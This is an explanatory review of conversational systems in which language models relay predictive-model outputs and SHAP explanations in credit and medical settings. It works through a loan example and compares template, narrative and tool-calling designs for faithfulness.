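# Language models as a conversational bridge to specialised predictive models: do they pass on the information faithfully?

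## What it means to put a language model between a person and a predictive model

A predictive model is a computer program that takes a fixed set of facts about a case and returns a number or a category, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a patient will die in hospital. Statisticians and engineers fit it to past cases whose outcomes they already know. The output is terse, and the calculation behind it is often too complicated for anyone to follow, so users need help interpreting it. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give some of that help. A user types a question in ordinary language, and the language model gets the answer from the predictive model and reports it in a few sentences. This is useful only if those sentences convey what the predictive model computed, without losing or inventing anything that matters.

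Consumers can already use a simple form of this arrangement. In August 2026 the credit bureau Experian began letting its UK customers see their credit scores inside ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Experian Lets UK Consumers Check Credit Through ChatGPT* (2026). The customer's next question is likely to be why the score is so low, and answering that takes a more complex system than looking up the score does.

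### The people and the programs

In an invented example, an applicant asks a German bank for a loan to be repaid over 48 months. The applicant has between 0 and 200 Deutsche Mark (DM) in a checking account and "no or unknown savings" on file. The bank's predictive model estimates the risk of default at 0.62, and the bank refuses the loan. The example is loosely based on a real record in German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used this dataset to study how language models explain refusals.

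Two people have a stake in that 0.62. The loan officer makes the decision and has to judge how far to rely on the model. The applicant has to live with the decision and wants to know what went wrong and whether to contest it. In a hospital, the two would be a doctor and a patient. They also differ in expertise. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that the people affected by credit, hiring and school models are laypeople by definition, and that an explanation is often their main means of understanding or challenging a refusal.

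Three pieces of software produce the answer. The predictive model computes the 0.62. The explanation method is a separate procedure that computes why the model gave that number, for instance by rerunning the model with some of the facts withheld. The conversational layer, which is the language model and the code around it, turns the user's question into a request to one of the other two programs and turns the result into text. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conversational layer strictly separate, so an engineer can replace it without changing the predictive model or the explanation method. The separation also lets the engineer trace an error in an answer to the program that produced it.

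A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, and then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It writes an answer one word or fragment at a time. By itself, this procedure doesn't check the answer against a database or a calculation, or connect to the bank's risk model.

The language model connects to the predictive model through a tool call. It writes a structured request instead of prose. The request names a function, such as `get_prediction`, and the applicant whose record the function should use. Ordinary code runs the function and adds the result to the text the language model continues from, so the reply can use the actual prediction of 0.62.

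### Why the language model does not make the prediction itself

Several groups have tried the simpler approach of dropping the predictive model and asking a chatbot to estimate the risk from the applicant's record. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open language models with LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, on loans from the US lender LendingClub. It reported each model's AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly drawn repaid loan above a randomly drawn defaulted one. Guessing gives 0.50. LightGBM, trained on 80 per cent of some 396,000 loans, reached 0.73, while the language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67. The language models' scores are respectable given that they had seen no examples from the data, but a lender with years of records has little reason to settle for them.

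Small models from 2024 are weak evidence of what language models can do in general, so a test of a stronger model is more informative. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier model. They gave it the whole table of training cases and asked it to classify new cases in a single pass, without tools. They then recombined the columns of 31 benchmark datasets into tables of different widths. As the tables got wider, all eight classical methods held steady or improved, but the language model got worse. From about 16 columns on, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the more common class.

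The ban on tools is important because a language model that can run code could fit a logistic regression to the same table. The prediction would then come from the regression, which would restore the arrangement with two models.

In medicine the results are less one-sided. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, found that AdaCare, a specialised model trained on the full set of structured hospital records, predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.94, while GPT-5 scored 0.81 from the same kind of data. With only ten training examples, AdaCare scored 0.80, and an older language model, GPT-4o, scored 0.86 when its prompt included worked examples. On doctors' free-text notes, the leading language models did better than specialised text models. The case for a specialised predictor is therefore strongest where the data are structured and there are many past cases to train on, which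 describes credit scoring fairly well and many hospital risk scores too.

Consistency matters as well as accuracy. A bank or hospital can test a fixed model on its own past cases before anyone uses it, and the same inputs will then give the same number. Prompted language models are less consistent. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compared the two approaches on intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain. It found that the language models' outputs varied substantially with the style of prompt, and therefore urges caution about reading the numbers as clinical risks. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* notes that cost and safety also affect the choice in emergency departments.

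*Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* gave eight language models 129 synthetic cases and measured how closely each one's weighting of the risk factors for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, matched that of a validated predictive model. The agreement scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.81. These differences matter even in systems that keep the specialised model. If a patient asks why her risk is high, and the conversational layer answers from the language model's general medical knowledge instead of calling the explanation method, the answer may be medically sound but describe different weights from those that produced her risk estimate.

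### Reporting another model and reporting oneself

A large body of research studies whether language models explain their own reasoning truthfully. This is also called faithfulness, but it is a separate problem from whether they accurately pass on another model's output. AlMarri and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked their language models how each feature affects repayment. Gemma-2-9B answered that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against the borrower, but when the researchers varied the inputs, high ratios raised Gemma's own estimate of repayment. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of mismatch across financial classification tasks, and Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude stated decision rules that its predictions did not follow.

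To expose such a mismatch, a researcher has to build a record of the language model's behaviour from outside. For the LendingClub loans, this took about 440 runs of the language model per loan explained. When the language model instead reports on a separate predictive model, a record already exists. The predictive model returned 0.62, the explanation method returned its own figures, and anyone who has those outputs can compare the text with them.

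### Why people want to ask in ordinary language

People wanted to talk to predictive models before ChatGPT existed. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who used explanation methods in their work: 14 doctors who also did research, and 12 policy researchers who studied models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them looked at lists of the features that had driven a prediction, and most valued these lists, but they disliked being unable to ask anything further. "It is extremely frustrating to just look at one explanation," one said, and 25 of the 26 considered full conversations with the model an important improvement. They spoke of treating the model as "another colleague" whom they could ask for reasons.

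Twenty-four interviewees wanted to stop having to learn and type commands, and 17 wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them. The second request is understandable, since only 11 understood the technical details of LIME, an early and popular method, and nobody understood those of any other. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) likewise write in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* that practitioners do not know which method to pick or how to interpret its results. Interviews like these show what practitioners want, but provide little evidence of whether a conversation would meet that demand. Twenty-four of the interviewees also wanted to be told how accurate an explanation was, which fluent prose does not convey by itself.

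If experienced users struggle with the raw figures, applicants are unlikely to understand them. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quality Without Usefulness* that understanding the output of explanation methods requires statistical training that the intended readers typically lack. A language model can turn the figures into sentences, and there is a case for having it do only that. In MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, the computer scientist Alexandra Zytek explains that her team's language model only rewords an explanation that another program has computed, which limits the opportunity for inaccuracies. Errors can still occur, and the team found that the more rules they added about style, the more likely the model was to introduce them.

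### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) mentions several ways to explain a single prediction, including counterfactuals, simpler stand-in models and feature attribution. Feature attribution gives every input a share of the result, and the paper describes it as extremely popular. The best-known form is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee based on a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players (*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, 2017).

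For the loan applicant, the calculation starts from the base value of 0.30, the average risk the predictive model outputs when it has no facts about this person. Most models cannot run with blank inputs, so the software fills the blanks with values from other applicants and averages the results. The average risk is 0.50 with only the 48-month term filled in, 0.45 with only the checking balance of 0–200 DM, and 0.67 with both. The savings record lowers the risk by 0.05 whatever else is filled in, so all three facts together give the actual prediction of 0.62.

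The loan term's share of the rise from 0.30 to 0.62 depends on when the term is added. If it is added first, it raises the risk by 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.50. If it is added after the balance, it raises the risk by 0.22, from 0.45 to 0.67, because in this model a long loan adds slightly more risk when the account is nearly empty. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages the term's contribution over all six possible orders of the three features.

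| Order in which the facts come in | Term | Balance | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| term, balance, savings | +0.20 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| term, savings, balance | +0.20 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| balance, term, savings | +0.22 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| balance, savings, term | +0.22 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| savings, term, balance | +0.20 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| savings, balance, term | +0.22 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **+0.21** | **+0.16** | **−0.05** |

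The usual formula reaches the same averages by going through sets of features instead of orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $i$ is the feature in question, $S$ is any set of the other features, and $v(S)$ is the average output with the features in $S$ filled in. The bracket is the difference that $i$ makes when it joins $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With three features it equals 1/3 when $S$ is empty or holds both of the others, and 1/6 when it holds one of them. For the term this gives

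$$\phi_{\text{term}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.50-0.30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.67-0.45) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.45-0.25) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.62-0.40) = 0.21$$

where 0.25, 0.45 and 0.40 in the last two brackets are the risks with the savings record included. The same steps give +0.16 for the balance and −0.05 for savings, and the shares add up to the prediction: 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.62. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way of dividing a prediction into such a sum that also gives a missing feature no share and never cuts a feature's share when its effect in the model grows. The number of sets doubles with every added feature. The credit model of Van den Bulck and colleagues uses 17, which makes 131,072 sets for the full list, though for models built from decision trees, as theirs is, a fast method computes the exact values.

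The applicant may care less about each input's share of the prediction than about what would have got the loan approved. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome, such as shortening the term to 24 months to bring the risk below the bank's limit. The SHAP values cannot show whether this would work, because +0.21 compares a 48-month term with no information about the term, not with a 24-month term. Finding out requires running the predictive model again on the altered application. Nguyen and colleagues give their language model a separate function for this kind of question, `explain_how_to_be_that`.

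### Two sentences about the same applicant

Suppose the conversational layer has the three SHAP values and the applicant asks why the bank refused. It might answer:

> The length of the loan counted most against you, followed by the low balance in your checking account, while your savings record counted slightly in your favour.

Or it might answer:

> The length of the loan counted most against you, followed by the low balance in your checking account. Your lack of savings also counted slightly against you.

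The first sentence is faithful to the SHAP values. The second has the right features in the right order but gets one sign wrong, reporting the −0.05 as counting against the applicant. In the German Credit model that Van den Bulck and colleagues trained, "no or unknown savings" counted in applicants' favour, perhaps because "unknown" includes people who save with another bank. The second sentence is still the more believable one, because most readers would expect missing savings to count against an applicant. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such an error a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the explanation it is supposed to report.

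A reader who has only the text cannot catch the error. The two sentences match in tone and confidence, and the false one is more plausible by common sense, the only test the applicant can apply. A minus sign in the explanation method's output would settle the question. Van den Bulck and colleagues told their language models to leave out the SHAP numbers and stay within 250 words. This is sensible when readers could not interpret a figure like +0.135, but it also removes the only thing they could check the wording against. The loan officer may at least be able to open the original figures. The applicant has only the sentence, and may spend the next year building up savings in the belief that a lack of them contributed to the rejection.

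## Working systems: how a question becomes a model call and an answer

Whether a false sentence like the one about savings can reach the applicant depends on how much of the conversational layer is a language model rather than ordinary code. Builders have split the work between the two in three ways. TalkToModel uses a language model only to interpret the question and replies with prewritten templates. In narrative systems, code computes everything in advance and a language model writes the text. Tool-calling systems such as SimXAI use a language model both to interpret the question and to write the reply.

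Two questions from the loan officer show the differences. The officer asks "Why is application 412 a bad risk?" and then "What if it were 24 months?" The system can answer the first question from the applicant's three SHAP values, but it has to run the predictive model again to answer the second. Suppose the new run returns a risk of 0.51, and the bank refuses any loan with a risk above 0.45. The shorter term would then lower the risk, but not enough for the bank to approve the loan.

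### A parser, a command and a template

In TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues released in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023, the language model never writes to the user. It is a parser, which means that it translates English into a small command language. In the notation of the paper, the officer's first question becomes something like this:

`explain(filter(data, id, 412, =), feature_importance)`

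The inner part selects one application and the outer part requests the importance of each feature. The language has 24 such operations. Some are simple, such as `count`, while others start a substantial calculation. For example, `cfe` searches for counterfactuals, and `mistakes` fits a small decision tree to describe the cases the predictive model gets wrong. Slack and colleagues found that the language could express 30 of the 31 typical questions about AI systems in a published bank, which other researchers had compiled from interviews with product designers.

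The parser needs examples to learn from. To avoid labelling thousands of questions by hand for each new dataset, Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates, each pairing a question with its command and leaving blanks for feature names and values. Software fills in the blanks from the new dataset, which typically yields 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs. The team used these pairs to fine-tune T5, an openly available language model from Google. T5 writes its commands in a plainer form than the notation above (`filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`, for instance), because language models translate more accurately into something close to English.

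A grammar limits the commands T5 can write by specifying which words may follow which. As T5 generates a command, the software sets the probability of every ungrammatical continuation to zero. Feature names must come from the dataset and numerical values from the user's question, so T5 cannot invent either.

The language model can still write a valid command that means something other than what the user asked, and the grammar guarantees that this command will run. The largest version of T5 produced exactly the right command for 63.5 per cent of about 200 test questions on German Credit. Where the structure of the command had not appeared in training, the figure was 44.6 per cent. The test also marks a command wrong if it reaches the right result by another route, but many of the misses must be real misreadings.

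Ordinary code then executes the command. For feature importance, the code runs SHAP and four settings of LIME and keeps the explanation that best matches the predictive model's behaviour. To measure this, it adds random noise to the features that each explanation ranks highest and records how much the prediction changes. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change a lot. If two explanations score almost the same, the code keeps the one that changes less when the input changes slightly.

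On German Credit, when Slack and colleagues changed the half of the features that SHAP ranked highest, the prediction moved only about half as far as when they changed the half that LIME ranked highest. The officer might therefore receive LIME's weights instead of the three SHAP values, unless the question asks for SHAP by name.

Finally, code puts the results into a template written for that operation. In one of the paper's sample conversations about diabetes, the reply gives body mass index (BMI) an average rank of 2.86 out of 8 features and calls it "highly important", wording that no language model chose. For application 412, the reply could present a savings record that lowered the risk as one that raised it only if a programmer had made a mistake in the template. That mistake would appear in every conversation until somebody fixed it.

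The follow-up question is harder. The grammar has an operation, `prev_filter`, that retrieves whatever group of cases the conversation last selected, so "What if it were 24 months?" can become:

`likelihood(change(prev_filter(conversation), duration, 24, set))`

Code does the lookup reliably, but T5 receives only the current question, from which it must infer that "it" refers to the loan term. The word "months" helps. If the officer had typed only "What if it were 24?", a command setting the applicant's age to 24 would have been just as grammatical.

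Nguyen and colleagues report a failure of this kind. A user asked TalkToModel what would happen if a patient's glucose were 50, and then "What if it was 105?" The system left glucose at 50, set the patient's BMI to 105, and reported that the patient was now likely to have diabetes. With glucose at 105, as the user intended, the model still predicted no diabetes. The reply accurately described the wrong calculation and listed both settings, so an attentive user could have noticed the absurd BMI. Templates that restate what the code ran always give users this chance to spot an error.

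### A SHAP table inside a prompt

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, took the other route. Code runs the predictive model and SHAP first and pastes the results into a prompt, and GPT-4 turns the prompt into a narrative. The prompt contains:

- a description of the dataset, of what the model predicts and of what each feature means;
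- an account of how SHAP works, followed by the prediction for this case and whether it turned out to be correct;
- the task, which is to write a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction, in at most eight sentences, using only the features with the largest SHAP values (ignoring the sign) and ending with a summary;
- a table with the value and the SHAP value of every feature.

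For application 412, the table would look like this:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Loan term | 48 months | +0.21 |
| Checking balance | 0–200 DM | +0.16 |
| Savings | none or unknown | −0.05 |

A bank couldn't copy this prompt unchanged for live applications, because it tells GPT-4 whether the prediction was correct. Researchers can supply this only because they know how the loans in their dataset ended. The prompt also asks for a *plausible* story, which is hard to reconcile with the minus sign for the savings record in the table.

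In a later paper from the same Antwerp group, *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) cut the table to the four most important features, sorted them by importance and added each feature's average value. They told the language model to make the order and direction of the features clear and to suggest briefly why each one could have had its effect. Those suggestions cannot come from SHAP, which gives no reasons. In their football example, GPT-4 wrote that goals raised a team's chance of an award because scoring is a key factor in a team's performance. This is sensible, but it is GPT-4's opinion, and the predictive model may have learnt the pattern for some other reason. The text does not separate such opinions from the report of the predictive model.

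The most recent prompt, from Van den Bulck and colleagues, includes the applicant's full profile, the three most important features, the decision threshold and the typical values among accepted applicants. Given this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a German Credit applicant that a 48-month term was "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants". A layperson can understand that much more easily than +0.21. It also suggests that an 18-month loan would have been approved, which nobody had tested.

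In this design, code determines the prediction and the SHAP values, and in later versions also which features the narrative should cover. The language model calls no functions, so it cannot call the wrong one. But it writes the whole narrative and can misstate even the facts it is given. Martens and colleagues include a narrative about a loan applicant whose data list the housing as "rent" and the savings as under 100 DM. GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives "in their own house" and has "a significant savings amount". This was the first response they received, so it is probably a fair sample of GPT-4's output at the time.

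One remedy is to have the language model revise its drafts. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) keeps a similar base prompt but returns each narrative to the language model that wrote it, which must then revise the text to address separate feedback on faithfulness and coherence. This can correct the errors about the house and the savings if the feedback identifies them.

The narrative design has no built-in way to answer the officer's second question, because the process ends when the text is finished. If the officer types "What if it were 24 months?" into the same chat, the language model has only the table to work from. It could subtract the term's +0.21 from 0.62 and report a risk of 0.41, which is below the bank's limit. But +0.21 is not the difference between a 48-month and a 24-month term, and the predictive model would have returned 0.51 if it had been run. The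 officer would see a precise figure that appears to come from the predictive model and invite the applicant to reapply for a loan that the bank would refuse again.

### A language model that calls functions

SimXAI avoids this problem by letting the language model run the predictive model. Its conversational layer combines written descriptions of eleven functions with a small language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 trained for tool use. Nguyen and colleagues derived the functions from the question bank that Slack and colleagues had used to check their grammar. The right-hand column below gives a question the loan officer might ask to trigger each function.

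| Function | What it returns | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| `get_prediction` | the prediction for one case | What did the model predict for 412? |
| `get_global_explanation` | how the model behaves in general | What matters most across all applicants? |
| `get_local_explanation` | why the model made this prediction | Why is 412 a bad risk? |
| `explain_why_not` | why it did not predict another outcome | Why isn't 412 a good risk? |
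| `explain_how_to_be_that` | changes that would produce a chosen outcome | What would make 412 a good risk? |
| `explain_how_to_still_be_this` | changes that would leave the outcome the same | What could change without affecting the result? |
| `explain_what_if` | the prediction after a given change | What if it were 24 months? |
| `get_model_performance` | a measure such as accuracy | How often is the model right? |
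| `get_data_information` | facts about the training and test data | Which loans did it learn from? |
| `get_model_information` | the type of model, its training and its limits | What kind of model is this? |
| `get_output_information` | the meaning of the output | What does 0.62 mean? |

The system processes each question in a loop:

1. The language model decides whether the question needs a function at all. If it doesn't, the language model answers from its own knowledge and the loop ends.
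2. Otherwise, it picks a function. For the officer's first question this should be `get_local_explanation`.
3. It fills in the arguments, here the application number and the prediction to explain.
4. If an argument is missing, it searches the earlier conversation, and if the information isn't there, it asks the user.
5. Code runs the function on the predictive model or the explanation method.
6. The language model writes a reply from the question, the conversation so far and the function's output.

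The system can now answer the follow-up question. The language model finds application 412 in the conversation, infers that 24 months refers to the loan term, and calls `explain_what_if`. The predictive model returns 0.51. If the officer had started the conversation with that question, the system should have asked which application it was about.

Such a system is easy to extend. Each function has a short description in plain English, which the language model uses to decide when to call it. Adding a twelfth function would take a description and some code, whereas extending TalkToModel in the same way would take new grammar rules and training templates, and another round of fine-tuning.

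Code now controls very little apart from the calculation in step 5, and every other step can introduce an error. In step 1, the language model may skip the function and explain from general knowledge why people default on loans. In step 2, it may choose the wrong function. This is sometimes harmless, because with only two possible outcomes, "why is it a bad risk?" and "why isn't it a good risk?" are practically the same question. But if it calls `explain_how_to_be_that` when the officer asks about 24 months, the answer might be about the checking balance instead. In step 3, it may supply an argument that is complete and valid but wrong, such as an age of 24. In step 6, it may misreport a correct result, as in the narrative design.

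The published loop has no step that compares the finished reply with the function's output. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the language model usually, but not always, chose the right function and reported its output faithfully.

### Two interfaces for heart risk

Doctors face the same kind of questions as the loan officer. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) connected GPT-4 to two programs that estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease. One is QRisk3, which UK guidelines recommend for estimating ten-year risk. The other is a machine-learning model that the team built with AutoPrognosis, a tool for automatically constructing medical prediction models.

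In the QRisk3 interface, GPT-4 can calculate a patient's risk, recalculate it after changing one variable, and consult the national clinical guidelines and the scientific paper that describes the score. In the interface to the AutoPrognosis model, it can calculate the risk, run SHAP, and consult a document on how the team built the model and which patients' data they used. GPT-4 follows the ReAct pattern, alternating between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool until it can answer. Imrie and colleagues did not train GPT-4 further. As in SimXAI, each tool has a short written description.

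In one sample conversation, a doctor asks for a patient's risk and then for the reasons. The AutoPrognosis model returns 4.2 per cent. GPT-4 then uses the SHAP values to explain that age and a family history of the disease raised the risk, while being a woman, not smoking and having a low level of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol, lowered it. In another conversation, GPT-4 reruns QRisk3 to show how far the patient's risk would fall if their blood pressure were normal. As in the 24-month loan example, the new figure comes from the predictive model.

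The documents matter too, because many questions about a prediction concern the model behind it. Imrie and colleagues asked GPT-4 on its own, ten times, which 21 features QRisk3 uses. Every answer left out at least one, and nine of the ten added features that QRisk3 doesn't have, such as asthma. With access to the paper, GPT-4 gave the correct list every time. Without the guidelines, it also kept giving the age range for risk scoring with QRisk3 as 40 to 84, although the guidelines had extended it to 25 to 84 in May 2023.

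Across 127 questions, GPT-4 succeeded on 126 with the tools and on 56 without them. This gap is less informative than it looks, because 30 of the questions asked for a particular patient's risk, the reasons for it or the effect of a change, and GPT-4 alone got all 30 wrong because it could not run the risk model. The near-perfect score with the tools is more interesting, but Imrie and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, asked each one once, and acknowledge that the set does not test vague or badly posed questions, although busy doctors will ask many of these. The team had not yet tried the interfaces with doctors, and calls this a critical next step.

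Imrie and colleagues also added a "source" view, which shows whether GPT-4 used a tool for an answer and, if so, which tool and with what input. This restores to a free-text system part of what a template provides. A doctor can see when GPT-4 answered without using a tool, and can correct an input error such as a blood pressure of 104 instead of 140. To catch wording that reverses the sign of a result, the doctor would also need to see the tool's output and take the time to compare it with the answer.

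### What templates protect and what they cost

Nguyen and colleagues, who designed SimXAI, compare it with three older systems that use templates: TalkToModel, InterroLang and XAgent. They rate the older systems high on faithfulness but weak or medium on handling context, and rate SimXAI high on both. These ratings are their own judgements of how each system works. The high faithfulness ratings are also not equivalent, because SimXAI's language model can misstate a result, though it usually doesn't, whereas a correct template cannot.

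An exchange with XAgent shows the weakness of templates. XAgent told a user that they would not get a loan, and the user typed "Why?" XAgent replied that it was not sure it had understood, and offered a list of questions to choose from. When Nguyen and colleagues put SimXAI in front of the same explanation method, the user got an answer, with a graph of the features that had influenced the prediction most. A system that cannot handle such an obvious question has failed at its main job. But the user could tell that XAgent had failed, whereas they could not tell from a fluent answer that one sign in it was reversed.

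An unconstrained language model is better at interpreting the question, because people leave things out and refer back to what they said earlier, but templates are safer for stating the result. A builder could combine them, letting a tool-calling model choose the function and its arguments while a template states the number, the order of the features and their signs. With only eleven functions, writing the templates would not take long. The replies would be stiff, and they would work badly for questions that need several results combined, but that seems acceptable for explaining a refused loan. The field has mostly moved towards letting language models write the replies, and Slack and colleagues listed replies written by a language model from the computed results as a next step for their own system, TalkToModel.

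### Batteries, city planning and the limits of a demonstration

Similar designs appear outside credit and medicine. In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that explains predictions of a battery's state of health, meaning its condition compared with when it was new. The user uploads data about a battery, and CatBoost, another predictive model built from decision trees, estimates its state of health. Code then places the estimate and its SHAP values in an "info prompt" that accompanies every question the user asks. This adds a conversation to the narrative design, but the user has to upload data again to get a new prediction.

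Bokstaller and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, first on documents about SHAP and batteries, then on a summary of the predictive model's overall patterns, and finally on sample questions with correct answers. The last step roughly halved Llama 2's loss on held-out examples, which measures how badly it predicts the wording of the correct answer. This is encouraging, but loss is a weak measure of faithfulness because a reversed sign may change only a word or two. They report that the chatbot sometimes hallucinated. They then surveyed 61 people about clarity, interpretability and mental effort, which could not show whether the explanations matched the SHAP values.

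*Broadening Access to Simulations for End-Users via Large Language Models* (Giabbanelli, Padilla and Agrawal, 2024) proposes an interface, not yet built, to the simulations that governments use to plan policy. The language model would first match the user's question to one of the available simulations, and ask for clarification if the match is poor. The system would then convert vague phrases, such as a "modest increase" in the minimum wage, into numbers, and leave every input the user did not mention at its default value. The answer would therefore depend on assumptions that the user did not make and may not see.

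Their best example shows how a reply can mislead by leaving something out. A city planner asks what new zoning rules would do to the number of fast-food outlets. The system could reply that the total would fall by 8.52 per cent. It could also reply, from the same simulation, that outlets would fall by 16.2 per cent in wealthy neighbourhoods and rise by 8.2 per cent in deprived ones, where people already face a higher risk of obesity. Both replies are faithful to the output, so no template or check on wording would prevent the first. But a planner who saw only that reply might adopt a policy that makes things worse for the people it was supposed to help.

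The plan for this interface shows where problems could arise. A working demonstration also proves that the parts fit together, which takes only one successful conversation. It doesn't show how often the answers are right, because the builders usually choose the questions and nobody counts the failures. Nguyen and colleagues make this criticism of several recent systems, including ECHO, which Vanbrabant and colleagues published in 2025. ECHO is a conversational system built, like SimXAI, around a tool-calling language model, but Nguyen and colleagues say it was presented as a demonstration without an evaluation.

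ECHO's designers accept that an answer may be unhelpful or wrong, and rely on a person to notice so that "the LLM can try again until the answer is satisfactory". Nguyen and colleagues object that a plausible answer will usually satisfy people whether or not it is correct. The loan officer could perhaps make the method work by checking each attempt against the SHAP values, but the applicant could not. If the system correctly told the applicant that a lack of savings had counted in their favour, they might well ask it to try again until it said, falsely, that this had counted against them.

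## Conceptual analysis: where information can be lost between model and reader

An explanation is plausible if it appears reasonable to a human reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. An answer that satisfies people can be plausible without being faithful, as the false sentence about savings was.

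This definition covers a single step from a model to an explanation. In a conversational system, the answer passes through several programs before a reader interprets it, and it can be faithful to one of these stages but not to another.

### The chain from question to belief

| Link | Faithful if | A failure with application 412 |
|---|---|---|
| Question to tool call | the function and its arguments match what the user asked | The officer asks "What if it were 24?", meaning months, and the system sets the applicant's age to 24. |
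| Predictive model to explanation method | the figures reflect how the predictive model behaves | SHAP ranks the loan term above the checking balance, although a higher balance would lower the risk by more. |
| Tool output to text | the text preserves what the tool returned and adds nothing unsupported | The −0.05 for savings becomes a reason for the refusal. |
| Text to the reader's belief | the reader can predict how the predictive model would treat similar cases | The applicant reads that the loan term counted most, reapplies for 24 months, and the bank refuses again. |

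Nguyen and colleagues separately measure the link from question to tool call and the link from tool output to text. They call the latter response-to-tool faithfulness, and state that it does not cover explanation-to-model faithfulness, which is how faithful the explanation method is to the predictive model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues make the same distinction. They check a narrative against the SHAP table, and note that the result applies to the predictive model only if the table is itself faithful to that model.

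Errors introduced between the tool's output and the language model's text are the easiest to prove, because both are recorded. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from credit risk. The language model received figures showing that a borrower's age, income and reason for borrowing had each lowered the risk, but wrote that all three had raised it. It also left out the loan amount, which had raised the risk. The narrative was fluent, put the borrower in the correct risk band and, according to the paper, "would pass casual review".

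A language model can report its tools' output accurately and still mislead the reader if that output is poor. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tried to measure the combined effect of the tools and the language model. They trained three programs to play Crafter, a survival game, each with its own priorities, such as finding diamonds or avoiding fights. Language models explained the programs' moves using SHAP and other tools. Another language model then drew five predictions from each explanation about what the program would do in an altered situation, and the researchers ran the program to check them.

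With an ordinary tool-using system, only 17 per cent of the predictions came true, although the explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. The share rose to 46 per cent when the language model had to test its claims first by altering the game and rerunning the program. The fluency scores did not reveal the failures, some of which may have come from the language models rather than from SHAP. A game with long-term plans is also harder to explain than a loan decision.

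Kim and colleagues also found that this kind of test works poorly on familiar tables of data. A language model can often guess what a credit model will predict from general knowledge about borrowers, so a correct guess does not prove that the explanation helped. Human readers can guess in the same way, and may believe an explanation has taught them something about the model when it has only matched what they already thought.

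### SHAP values depend on the comparison

The +0.21 for the loan term on application 412 is measured from the average risk across all applicants. The bank could instead compare the application with a single approved applicant who has the same savings record but asked for a 24-month loan and has more than 200 DM in the account. Suppose the predictive model gives this person a risk of 0.32. Lengthening the term to 48 months alone raises the risk to 0.41, and lowering the balance to 0–200 DM alone raises it to 0.51. Making both changes gives application 412, with a risk of 0.62. Averaging over the two possible orders, as before, gives a contribution of (0.09 + 0.11) / 2 = 0.10 for the term and (0.19 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.20 for the balance.

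| Feature | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with one approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Loan term | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Checking balance | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| Savings | −0.05 | 0 |

The predictive model and the application are the same in both columns, but the main reason for the refusal changes from the term to the balance, and the savings record no longer matters. Neither column contains an error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that their results have meaning only relative to assumptions like this one, and that researchers should report the assumptions along with the results. A sentence such as "the length of the loan counted most against you" leaves out the assumption, and few applicants would think to ask whom they were being compared with.

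A related choice is how to fill the gap when the software withholds a fact. Values taken from other applicants can produce odd combinations, because features in loan data are correlated. Long loans tend to be large, for example, but the software may run the predictive model on an applicant who wants 48 months to repay 300 DM. The model's training data contain few such cases, so its prediction may be arbitrary. The alternative is to fill gaps only with values that are likely given the known facts. A feature that the predictive model doesn't use can then be counted as contributing to the prediction, because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

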